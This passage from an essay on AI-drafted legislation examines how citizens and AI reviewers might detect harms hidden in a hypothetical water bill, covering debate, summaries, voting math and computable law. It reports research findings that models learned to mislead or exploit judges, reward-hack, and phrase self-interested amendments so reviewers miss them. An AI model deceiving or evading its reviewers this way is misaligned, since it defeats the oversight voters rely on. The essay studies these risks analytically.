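The researchers hope tax agencies will use such models to close loopholes. They released only five of the 36 schemes, partly to avoid helping people who want to use them. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones presumably find and write loopholes more reliably.

Simulation might find combined effects that no reviewer has thought to look for. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, turned tax rules into a formal model and had simulated taxpayers try the actions it allowed. Unusually profitable sequences of actions pointed to possible loopholes, and the prototype exposed one in a case study. A simulated operator that tried every action the Water Services Bill permits might find that draining the reservoir is profitable, even if nobody had suspected clauses 88, 417 and 903.

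The main difficulty is translating the law into formal rules, which even the larger language models did not do well enough. The simulation would also miss any scheme that depended on facts outside the bill, such as the link between the pumps and the gauge in Mill Lane, unless someone had included those facts in the simulation.

### Comparing a bill with existing law

Many bills consist largely of instructions for editing other laws, so a reader can't tell what such a bill does without looking up the text it changes. Tom Graves, then a Republican representative from Georgia, told Roll Call (2019) that a single line reading "strike this" could remove 100 pages of current law without lawmakers knowing what was in those pages.

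In October 2022, the US House released the Comparative Print Suite to members and staff, who can use it to see how existing law would read after a bill's amendments. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) explains how it works. The software searches a bill for phrases such as "is amended" and converts each amendment into a formal instruction, such as deleting the word "or" at the end of a subparagraph. It then retrieves the existing law and applies the change.

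A committee lawyer quoted in the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) had spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand that the software produced in ten seconds. Engadget reports that the software returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. This keeps invented text out of the result.

But the comparison is often incomplete. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the software on bills from the 2021–2023 Congress, which contained 194,151 amendments. It interpreted 94.5 percent of them but applied only 69 percent. Sometimes its database lacked the law being amended. In other cases the words to be replaced weren't where the bill said they were, which could mean that the drafter had made a mistake.

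According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), all House staff can use the suite to compare two versions of a bill, and more than 400 can also compare a bill with existing law. More than 70 Senate staff have the same access through a pilot program. The House runs the suite on an internal site, so voters cannot use it to check a bill.

Comparing versions would help most in catching a small edit under a dull heading, such as the 1999 "technical amendments" to copyright law. It would also reveal a clause added the night before a vote.

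But a bill can change what a law does without changing its words. The moratorium on state AI laws would have stopped states from enforcing their statutes while leaving the text unchanged. A comparison would have shown a new paragraph of federal law, but not which state laws it suspended. It would also have shown the tax deduction behind the grain glitch, but not how much the deduction favored farmers who sold through a cooperative. If the reservoir clauses were all new text, the comparison would just reproduce them.

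### Summaries of bills

Most voters would probably see an AI reviewer's work as a short summary. The Congressional Research Service found that very few AI summaries met its standards. Some developers now also use AI to grade the summaries. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training frontier models, describes a test in which a model summarizes 3,269 federal bills. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each summary with a reference summary and grades it on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and whether it contains anything invented.

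Such a test can miss the omissions that matter most when a drafter has hidden a provision. If the reference summary of the Water Services Bill left out clause 612, a model could leave it out too and still score well for completeness.

AI summaries can also be slanted. The nearest evidence is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which examined AI summaries of speeches in the European Parliament. Whether a summary included a speaker's contribution depended partly on when the person spoke, in which language and for which party. Claude models in particular covered left-of-center parties more completely. The models covered speeches in less common languages less well, even when working from official translations.

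A bill has no speakers, but if position has a similar effect there, where the drafter puts a clause could matter again, even though the AI reviewer has processed the whole text. Political slant could influence which costs a summary mentions first. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure models' political bias with questionnaires designed for people. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would summarize a water bill.

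### Do AI critics help people judge?

AI systems that point out possible flaws in a text can help people notice more of them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who saw AI critiques of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone.

People can also sometimes judge work they couldn't have produced. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46 percent of a set of Chinese college entrance mathematics questions, more than people did unaided. People who critiqued its answers did better, but still reached the right conclusion only 53 percent of the time.

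People find it harder to judge a system they already trust. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but made no difference overall.

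In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, if an AI reviewer with a good record cleared the Water Services Bill, voters might look up a few clauses, find that the reviewer had described them correctly, and become more confident that the bill contained nothing harmful.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had outperformed either alone. They concluded that people had probably helped because they knew some answers the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In a referendum, residents would keep some of this advantage because they know things about their city that no model has been given, such as which pumps feed Mill Lane.

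An AI reviewer can also go wrong because of how its developers trained it. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about results up to 2024, it is well documented that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading the people who judge it. This applies to reviewers as much as to drafters. If a company rewarded its AI reviewer for reports that readers found convincing, training could favor persuasive reports over accurate ones.

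Training two systems against each other may reduce the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through debate did less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, training debaters with a weaker AI as judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge.

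### Debates in front of people and weaker models

People seem to judge better after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of whom were skeptical about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth only about half the time, accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

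A single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49 percent of those judges kept their correct answer. Voters whose only AI adviser is the drafter's own system are in much the same position, although some will also have heard from the opposing campaign.

Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser again did not improve it. Every question had two possible answers, so 58 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

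Weaker AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Having more AI judges deliberate or vote did not significantly help. A city that used a cheap model to judge debates about its bills might therefore get no benefit from the debates.

Debate should work better on a bill because debaters can quote the text. The clearest successes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* came from experiments in which debaters could show the judge verified quotations from a story the judge hadn't read. In those experiments, judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Most voters haven't read the bill either, and a debater can prove that clause 612 exists by quoting it. But researchers at Google DeepMind found no such benefit on general knowledge and science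 questions where debaters had no text to quote. Predicting how the operator will use clause 903 is probably more like answering those questions.

These debates also began with a question someone had already chosen. Carro and colleagues' debaters each made three statements of up to 100 words about a single claim. In a 1,000-clause bill, someone has to suspect the right clauses before a debate about them can start.

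### Many reviewers against one drafter

None of these experiments tested whether citizens with AI help could find what a capable drafter had hidden in a full-length bill. The tests of legal search used laws that nobody had designed to fool the software, and the debates were about short factual claims. Any judgment about how well citizens would do therefore has to combine results from easier or different tasks.

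Using several reviewers helps because only one of them needs to find the harm. If ten AI reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of spotting the reservoir scheme, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent.

A drafter that can consult a reviewer before publishing a bill can discard any draft the reviewer objects to. If the reviewer catches 95 percent of harmful drafts and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of 100 gets past it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because the reviewer would tend to catch or miss versions of the same scheme together, but even a very good reviewer gives limited protection once the drafter can consult it freely. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) found that language models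 could phrase self-interested amendments so that a model reviewer detected them less often.

The drafter can't do this with a reviewer it has never seen, such as a model released after the text becomes final. But a new reviewer helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewers the drafter has already tested.

Jurayj and colleagues' tax cases suggest how common shared mistakes can be. When the researchers accepted GPT-5's answer only if two separate attempts agreed, the number of wrong answers fell from 24 to 9. In those 9 cases, the model had reached the same wrong figure twice. Independent errors would seldom match to the dollar. With o3, the two attempts agreed on a wrong figure in 17 cases out of 100.

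Discussion among similar models can make their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues studied panels of AI judges. When a panel wasn't diverse, judges in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than from the wrong answer to the right one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

If all ten reviewers of the Water Services Bill ran on the same model, their combined chance of finding the reservoir scheme could therefore be much closer to 30 percent than to 97. The risk that they all miss it is greatest when they run on the drafter's model and the harm is accidental, because whatever led the drafter to overlook the connection between the three clauses would probably lead its copies to overlook it too.

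A copy of the drafter might rediscover a deliberate scheme when someone asks how the operator could abuse the bill, because it has the skill to invent the scheme itself. But it would lack any information the drafter got from elsewhere, such as an unpublished survey of the pipes. Reviewers from other companies would have different weaknesses, though perhaps not very different if the companies trained them on similar text.

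### Which alarms to believe

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful clauses and objects to only 2 percent of harmless ones. If the Water Services Bill has one harmful clause, the reviewer will raise about 20 false alarms, so each alarm has only about a 4 percent chance of identifying the harmful clause. Using ten different reviewers makes it more likely that at least one catches the clause, but it could also produce up to 200 false alarms.

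Some alarms, such as those about clause 612 or Schedule 7, are easy to check. The reservoir scheme takes longer to explain, but a newspaper could set out the three clauses side by side and show how the operator would use them. Once an AI reviewer has found a harm of this kind, people can check it for themselves and don't have to trust the reviewer.

An alarm about the safety case is much harder to settle, because when a warning names no wrong step, a voter cannot tell whether it is true, mistaken or invented. Her confidence may be some guide, since Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident after a debate were more often right. But the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study tended to be overconfident, especially when they were more than 80 percent sure.

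AI also makes it easier to raise alarms in bad faith. Opponents of a good bill could publish a hundred plausible warnings in the week before the vote, and each might take an expert an hour to answer. The operator could do the same to its own bill, so that a true warning about the reservoir appeared among dozens of false ones. Voters who had checked several and found nothing would have less reason to look at the next one.

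## What should citizens do when they cannot tell whether a bill is harmful?

Citizens have to vote on the Water Services Bill whether or not reviewers have found everything in it. Voting no may also do harm, because the pipes would keep leaking. A voter therefore has to weigh the benefit of fixing the pipes against any harm that reviewers may have missed.

### Voting after a clean review

Suppose 5 percent of AI-drafted bills hide a harm, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful ones without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 1,000 bills, 950 are harmless and 50 are harmful. Reviewers catch 30 of the 50, so 970 bills get a clean review and 20 of those are harmful. The risk that a bill hides a harm after a clean review is therefore

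0.02/0.97 ≈ 2.1 percent.

Let G be what a voter gains from a harmless bill compared with existing law, and L what she loses on balance from a harmful one. She should vote no only if 0.02 × L > 0.95 × G, or

L > 47.5 × G.

In the earlier example of the new water pipes, the voter gains 30 a year if the bill hides no charge and loses 20 if it does. At these odds, she should clearly vote yes. A no vote would be justified only if the possible loss exceeded 1,425 a year (47.5 × 30). No ordinary surcharge comes near that, but the harm from lead in the drinking water might.

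The threshold rises quickly as reviewers improve:

| Harmful bills that reviewers catch | Risk after a clean review | Vote no if L/G is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 |
| 60% | 2.1% | 47.5 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 190 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1,900 |

Nobody has measured what share of AI-drafted bills hide a harm, and the answer depends heavily on that share. If it were 20 percent instead of 5, the threshold with 60 percent detection would fall from 47.5 to 10. The detection rate is also unreliable if the drafter can test its bills on the reviewers first. Every harmful bill it submitted would then be one they had missed, so voters would learn nothing from a clean review and the top row of the table would apply.

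The calculation also assumes that drafters don't react to how people vote. A voter who stands to gain 30 or lose 20 should vote yes until about 79 percent of drafts hide the charge, so a drafter can hide it in most bills before the voter has reason to vote no. The city may therefore need rules that make such charges harder to hide, even if voting yes is right for each bill.

A harm matters less if voters can reverse it. Suppose a law would last twenty years, but voters would repeal it after four if they noticed it was harmful. They risk four years of losses for the chance of twenty years of gains, so they should vote no only if the yearly loss would be more than 237.5 times the yearly gain. Early repeal doesn't help if the damage is already permanent.

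A voter's best choice also depends on how well existing law is working. Suppose a bill to replace old pipes has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and a voter would gain 20 from a good bill or lose 1,000 from a harmful one. She should vote no, because her expected loss of 50 is larger than her expected gain of 19. If the old pipes then start bursting and make existing law 40 worse for her, she stands to gain 60 or lose 960. She should now vote yes, because her expected gain of 57 is larger than her expected loss of 48. But in the model by Asriyan and colleagues, drafters write more bad bills when voters have a greater need for change, so she shouldn't assume that the chance of harm is still 5 percent.

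Voters can sometimes reject a bill and get a better one later. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines municipalities whose voters had rejected a land preservation measure. Municipalities that tried again did not systematically revise their approach, but voters appeared to respond well to those that did.

### Asking the drafter for proof

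A city could refuse any bill unless its drafter, who usually knows the text best, shows that it contains no hidden harm. The drafter might have to publish what each household would pay, who would gain which powers, and the reason for every change.

Such a rule can block far fewer harmless bills than rejecting every bill would. Suppose that all 20 harmful bills with a clean review fail the standard of proof, along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Losing the 95 harmless bills to avoid the 20 harmful ones is worthwhile if L is more than 4.75 times G. If half of the harmful bills met the standard, L would have to be more than 9.5 times G.

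The rule therefore works only if harmful bills fail the test much more often than good ones. It should work well for the meter charge, since the operator would have to publish its tariff. It would work badly for clause 230, because the safety case behind it already looks like proof. The city could accept only arguments that would still hold if they contained a few errors, but the drafter of a good bill may not have such an argument.

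Requiring proof that a bill is harmless also favors existing law, which never had to pass the same test and may be harmful.

The city could reduce the paperwork by asking for proof only about clauses that charge people, take something from them or give someone new powers. But a drafter who knew this could put part of the harm in a clause that does none of these things, such as Clause 417, which only defines an emergency.

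### Shorter laws and the case for detail

Limiting a 1,000-clause bill to fifty clauses would cut the reading time from 33 hours to 100 minutes. It would also make combined effects easier to find, because reviewers would have 19,600 groups of three clauses to check instead of 166 million. At two minutes per group, 1,000 volunteers could check them all in about 40 minutes.

The drafter could respond by splitting the Water Services Bill into twenty bills. Voters might pass clause 88 this year, clause 417 next year and clause 903 the year after, without seeing them together. Reviewers would have to check each new bill against the earlier ones, which would bring back most of the work the limit had saved.

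A short law can also do harm by removing protections. Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, claimed that the state's AI tool had helped remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation, according to Schneier on Security. Someone still has to judge which words are unnecessary, since a city could also shorten its water law by deleting the requirement to test for lead.

Politics also limits how far laws can be simplified. In *Catala*, a paper on a programming language for law, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) don't expect legal complexity to fall much anywhere, because political compromise requires fine distinctions.

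Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for more detailed laws in a post on Schneier on Security. The executive decides whatever details a legislature leaves out, so writing more detail gives the legislature more control. They cite research that measured how precisely US federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 divided power among agencies and officials. Significant laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches.

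Legislators without much staff have often relied on lobbyists for this detail. Sanders and Schneier cite another study, which found that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. An AI system could give these legislators expertise that doesn't come from a lobbyist. It could also catch inconsistencies, such as when an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but leaves one out.

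In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to specify what laws meant, so Congress now has to spell out more details itself or explicitly delegate them. Sanders and Schneier add that legislators still have political reasons to stay vague and let someone else make the hard decisions.

A simple statute may just move complexity into regulations and court decisions. If the Water Services Bill says that charges must be "reasonable", the operator will decide what that means until a customer sues, and then a judge will. Voters get one vote on a schedule of charges if it is in the bill, but usually none on a regulation or a judgment.

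A commenter on Schneier on Security objected that detail written by AI is useless, because the AI system either applies a principle correctly, in which case the law could simply state the principle, or applies it wrongly. But a law that states only the principle leaves someone else to apply it, and Sanders and Schneier want the legislature to keep that power.

Sanders and Schneier's argument that detailed laws can limit the executive is weaker when nobody who approves a law understands its details, because the drafter then chooses the limits. They acknowledge that technology companies or legislators could manipulate AI-written law to favor one group, but they don't think this is dramatically different from what lobbyists do now.

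### Laws that a computer can run

Voters could cope with more detailed bills if a computer could work out the overall effect for them. Governments have begun to translate some laws into computer code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to a New Zealand program in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be ready for digital use since 2018 as well. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales turned a regulation on community gaming into code, which its consumer agency used to build a compliance tool.

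The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed. Laws tend to state a general rule first and add exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home. A later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the exemption for people who used it on a different home within the previous two years. Catala lets programmers write rules and exceptions in the same order as the law, with each piece of code beside the text it implements, so lawyers can compare the two.

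Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to translate the French rules on family benefits, which cover 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. Their program matched the government's online simulator in every case they could compare. When they examined the simulator's source code, they found that it omitted an exception for families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's developers then corrected the error.

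A program like this would expose some shrouded attributes in the Water Services Bill. The programmer has to list every input before writing the rules, so the unpublished meter tariff would appear as a missing number. A household could also enter its details and see its charge under Schedule 7 for each of the next twenty years.

But Catala is meant for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes, benefits and pensions. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a study of Dutch insolvency law, notes that tax law suits this approach because it contains relatively few terms that need interpretation, and that formal methods may struggle with vague ones. A term like "reasonable" is harder to code than "the reservoir is below 60 percent", so a drafter could put a harm in vague wording instead of in a calculation.

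Someone also has to check that the program matches the law. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of section 121, written in Catala, to 18 law students who had never programmed. They had secretly reversed a comparison sign, so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The students didn't know US tax law well, and Merigoux and colleagues found the result encouraging for a two-hour session, but it still suggests that people will vouch for code they have misread.

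AI can do much of the work of translating rules into programs. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then used worked examples to find and repair errors. The best program got every test return right, while GPT-6 working directly from the instructions with web search got 66 percent. The repair method may explain only part of the improvement, because GPT-6 also got every return right with a simpler form of debugging. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the simpler form than with the repair method.

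Han and colleagues point out that passing these tests doesn't show that a program would be correct for every taxpayer. Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes because the tax agency has already interpreted the law and written instructions for ordinary people. A drafter who wanted to hide a harm could make it occur only under conditions that tests were unlikely to cover.

An incorrect program may run without any sign of error. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes attempts to translate rules into code with a model from January 2024. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but contained errors that were found only during work on the paper. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check for them.

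Independent tests would help, but they are hard to find. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that earlier projects mostly compared legal programs with a government's own code, a calculator or other programs, and that none compared them with independent records of real outcomes as the law changed. If one AI system writes a bill, the program that implements it and the tests, all three may match only because they contain the same mistake.

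The city would also have to decide whether the text or the program is the law when the two disagree. If the text prevails, voters can take reassurance from a program that doesn't match the law they are getting. If the program prevails, most voters can't read the law.

### Trial periods, expiry dates and repeal

The city can limit the damage a bad law does before people notice harms that reviewers missed. One way is staged commencement, which brings a law into force gradually. Suppose the Water Services Bill would last twenty years and applied to only one of the city's twenty equal districts for the first two. The city would lose about 9.5 percent of the bill's benefits to the delay. If the trial was certain to reveal any harm, it would be worthwhile whenever L was more than about 4.5 times G, whereas rejecting the bill outright would be worthwhile only if L was more than 47.5 times G.

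Still, a trial can miss some harms. The operator could behave well for two years and then drain the reservoir in the third. Damage from lead may take longer than two years to show. The whole city also shares one reservoir, so a trial in one district might reveal little about the bill's effect on it. Introducing the clauses one at a time would be no better, because a combined effect appears only once all of them are in force.

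An expiry date makes a law lapse unless voters renew it. This matters because laws tend to last once people pass them. In American states, policies that narrowly win a referendum are much more likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly lose. With an expiry date, supporters have to win another vote, when voters can judge the law by its results.

The drafter can plan around a fixed expiry date. Under Schedule 7 the charge is still only 76 in the fifth year, so voters who value the pipes at 100 would renew the law well before the charge passes that level. The renewal bill would also have to pass, because the city would otherwise have no law for running its new pipes, and riders are most likely to succeed on bills that have to pass. A company might charge more to lay pipes under a contract that could end after five years.

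Making laws easier to repeal avoids the need for a fixed date. For example, a petition signed by 5 percent of residents could force a vote on any clause. Voters could then remove the football ground lease and keep the pipes, which they couldn't do in the original referendum. But someone first has to discover the harm and trace it to a clause. Once the lease has started, the operator may also demand compensation for losing it.

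Clauses that depend on each other are harder to repeal separately. Removing clause 88 would stop the operator from draining the reservoir for profit, but the operator would then have to wait for the regulator's approval even when a main really did burst. Congress needed 17 pages to fix the grain glitch. Easy repeal also lets a well-funded opponent attack a good law repeatedly until voters get tired of defending it.

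### Citizens as authors and as editors

These rules depend partly on citizens correcting laws after they pass, which raises the question of whether this gives citizens enough control. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that citizens in a democracy should be both authors and editors of the law. As authors, they choose policies or the people who make them. As editors, they challenge particular decisions through courts, ombudsmen, protest groups and public opinion.

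Citizens acting as authors guard against missing a policy that would serve the common interest, while citizens acting as editors guard against adopting one that only seems to serve it. Pettit includes in the second kind of mistake policies that insiders secretly shape for their own benefit. A hidden harm in a law is also a mistake of this kind, so citizens need editorial power to deal with it.

A vote on an AI-drafted bill awkwardly combines the roles of author and editor. Pettit normally treats a referendum as a form of authorship. But the seventeenth-century writer James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose laws and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them, and Pettit describes that assembly's power as editorial. Voters who can only accept or reject an AI system's text are in much the same position, although most editors can also ask for changes.

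Pettit opposes government by regular referendum because it can produce decisions that make no sense together. Suppose three voters consider three connected statements about the city's water:

| Voter | The city needs new pipes | If it needs new pipes, charges must rise | Charges must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

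Each voter's views are consistent, but the majority has decided that the city needs pipes, that pipes require higher charges, and that charges must not rise. Pettit argues that nobody can challenge such decisions with reasons, because no consistent set of reasons supports them. A legislature can notice the contradiction and reconsider, but the public is too large and loosely organized to do so.

An AI drafter could resolve the contradiction by picking two of the answers and writing the next bill to fit them. Pettit considers a similar solution, in which a body interprets inconsistent referendum results, but objects that it would take power away from the people.

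Pettit says citizens can challenge a government effectively only if it is clear what the government is doing and how it justifies its actions. They also need widely shared ideas about what counts as a good reason, and courts or other forums they trust to be impartial.

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a related demand of the law itself. He listed eight ways to fail to make law, including failing to make it public and failing to make it clear, and called the corresponding requirements the internal morality of law. *Positivism and Legality* (Waldron, 2008) argues that Fuller's main opponent, H. L. A. Hart, never clearly answered whether law must meet these requirements to exist. Hart seemed to accept this in some writings and deny it in others.

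The unpublished meter tariff fails Fuller's requirement that law be public, because customers owe money under a rule they can't read. But clause 612 and the three reservoir clauses are each public and clear. A drafter can therefore hide a harm in a bill even when every clause is public and clear.

*Publicity and the Rule of Law* argues for a stricter standard, that public law should be common knowledge, so people should know the law and know that others know it. Clause 612 would fail this test even if every copy of the bill contained it. The standard is also useful to editors, since a resident who thinks only she has noticed the clause may see no point in protesting. Meeting it for all 1,000 clauses would be hard, but the city could do so for a few important ones by printing them on the ballot paper.

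Citizens can still demand changes to a law after a harm appears. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh's account of Victorian Britain, where publicity about abuses in factories and on emigrant ships angered the public, and the government responded with reforms. This worked because people could see the abuses. Customers who overpay because the operator drained the reservoir may not see the cause and may blame a dry year instead.

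Pettit describes three ways newspaper editors control what authors write, and hidden harms weaken each of them. Editors can reject or change an article, but citizens can't challenge a harm they haven't found. Authors may censor themselves because they expect an editor to object, but a drafter who expects nobody to notice has no reason to. Editors also share responsibility for an article they leave alone, because they could have stopped it. It is hard to say that voters share responsibility in this way when they approved a text whose harm no reviewer could detect.

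If people discover a harmful clause only after it has taken effect, amending the law can stop further harm and perhaps compensate those already hurt. Repeal and a refund might be nearly as good as catching the clause before the vote if it caused an excessive water charge, but not if children drank contaminated water because of it.

Pettit also wants citizens to set rules in advance that make later challenges less necessary. To protect its ability to discover harms, the city could require a separate vote on any clause that reduces testing, record-keeping or access to the courts. Clause 230 would then have to appear on the ballot by itself. A drafter might get around the rule by keeping the annual lead tests but changing which taps the inspectors sample.
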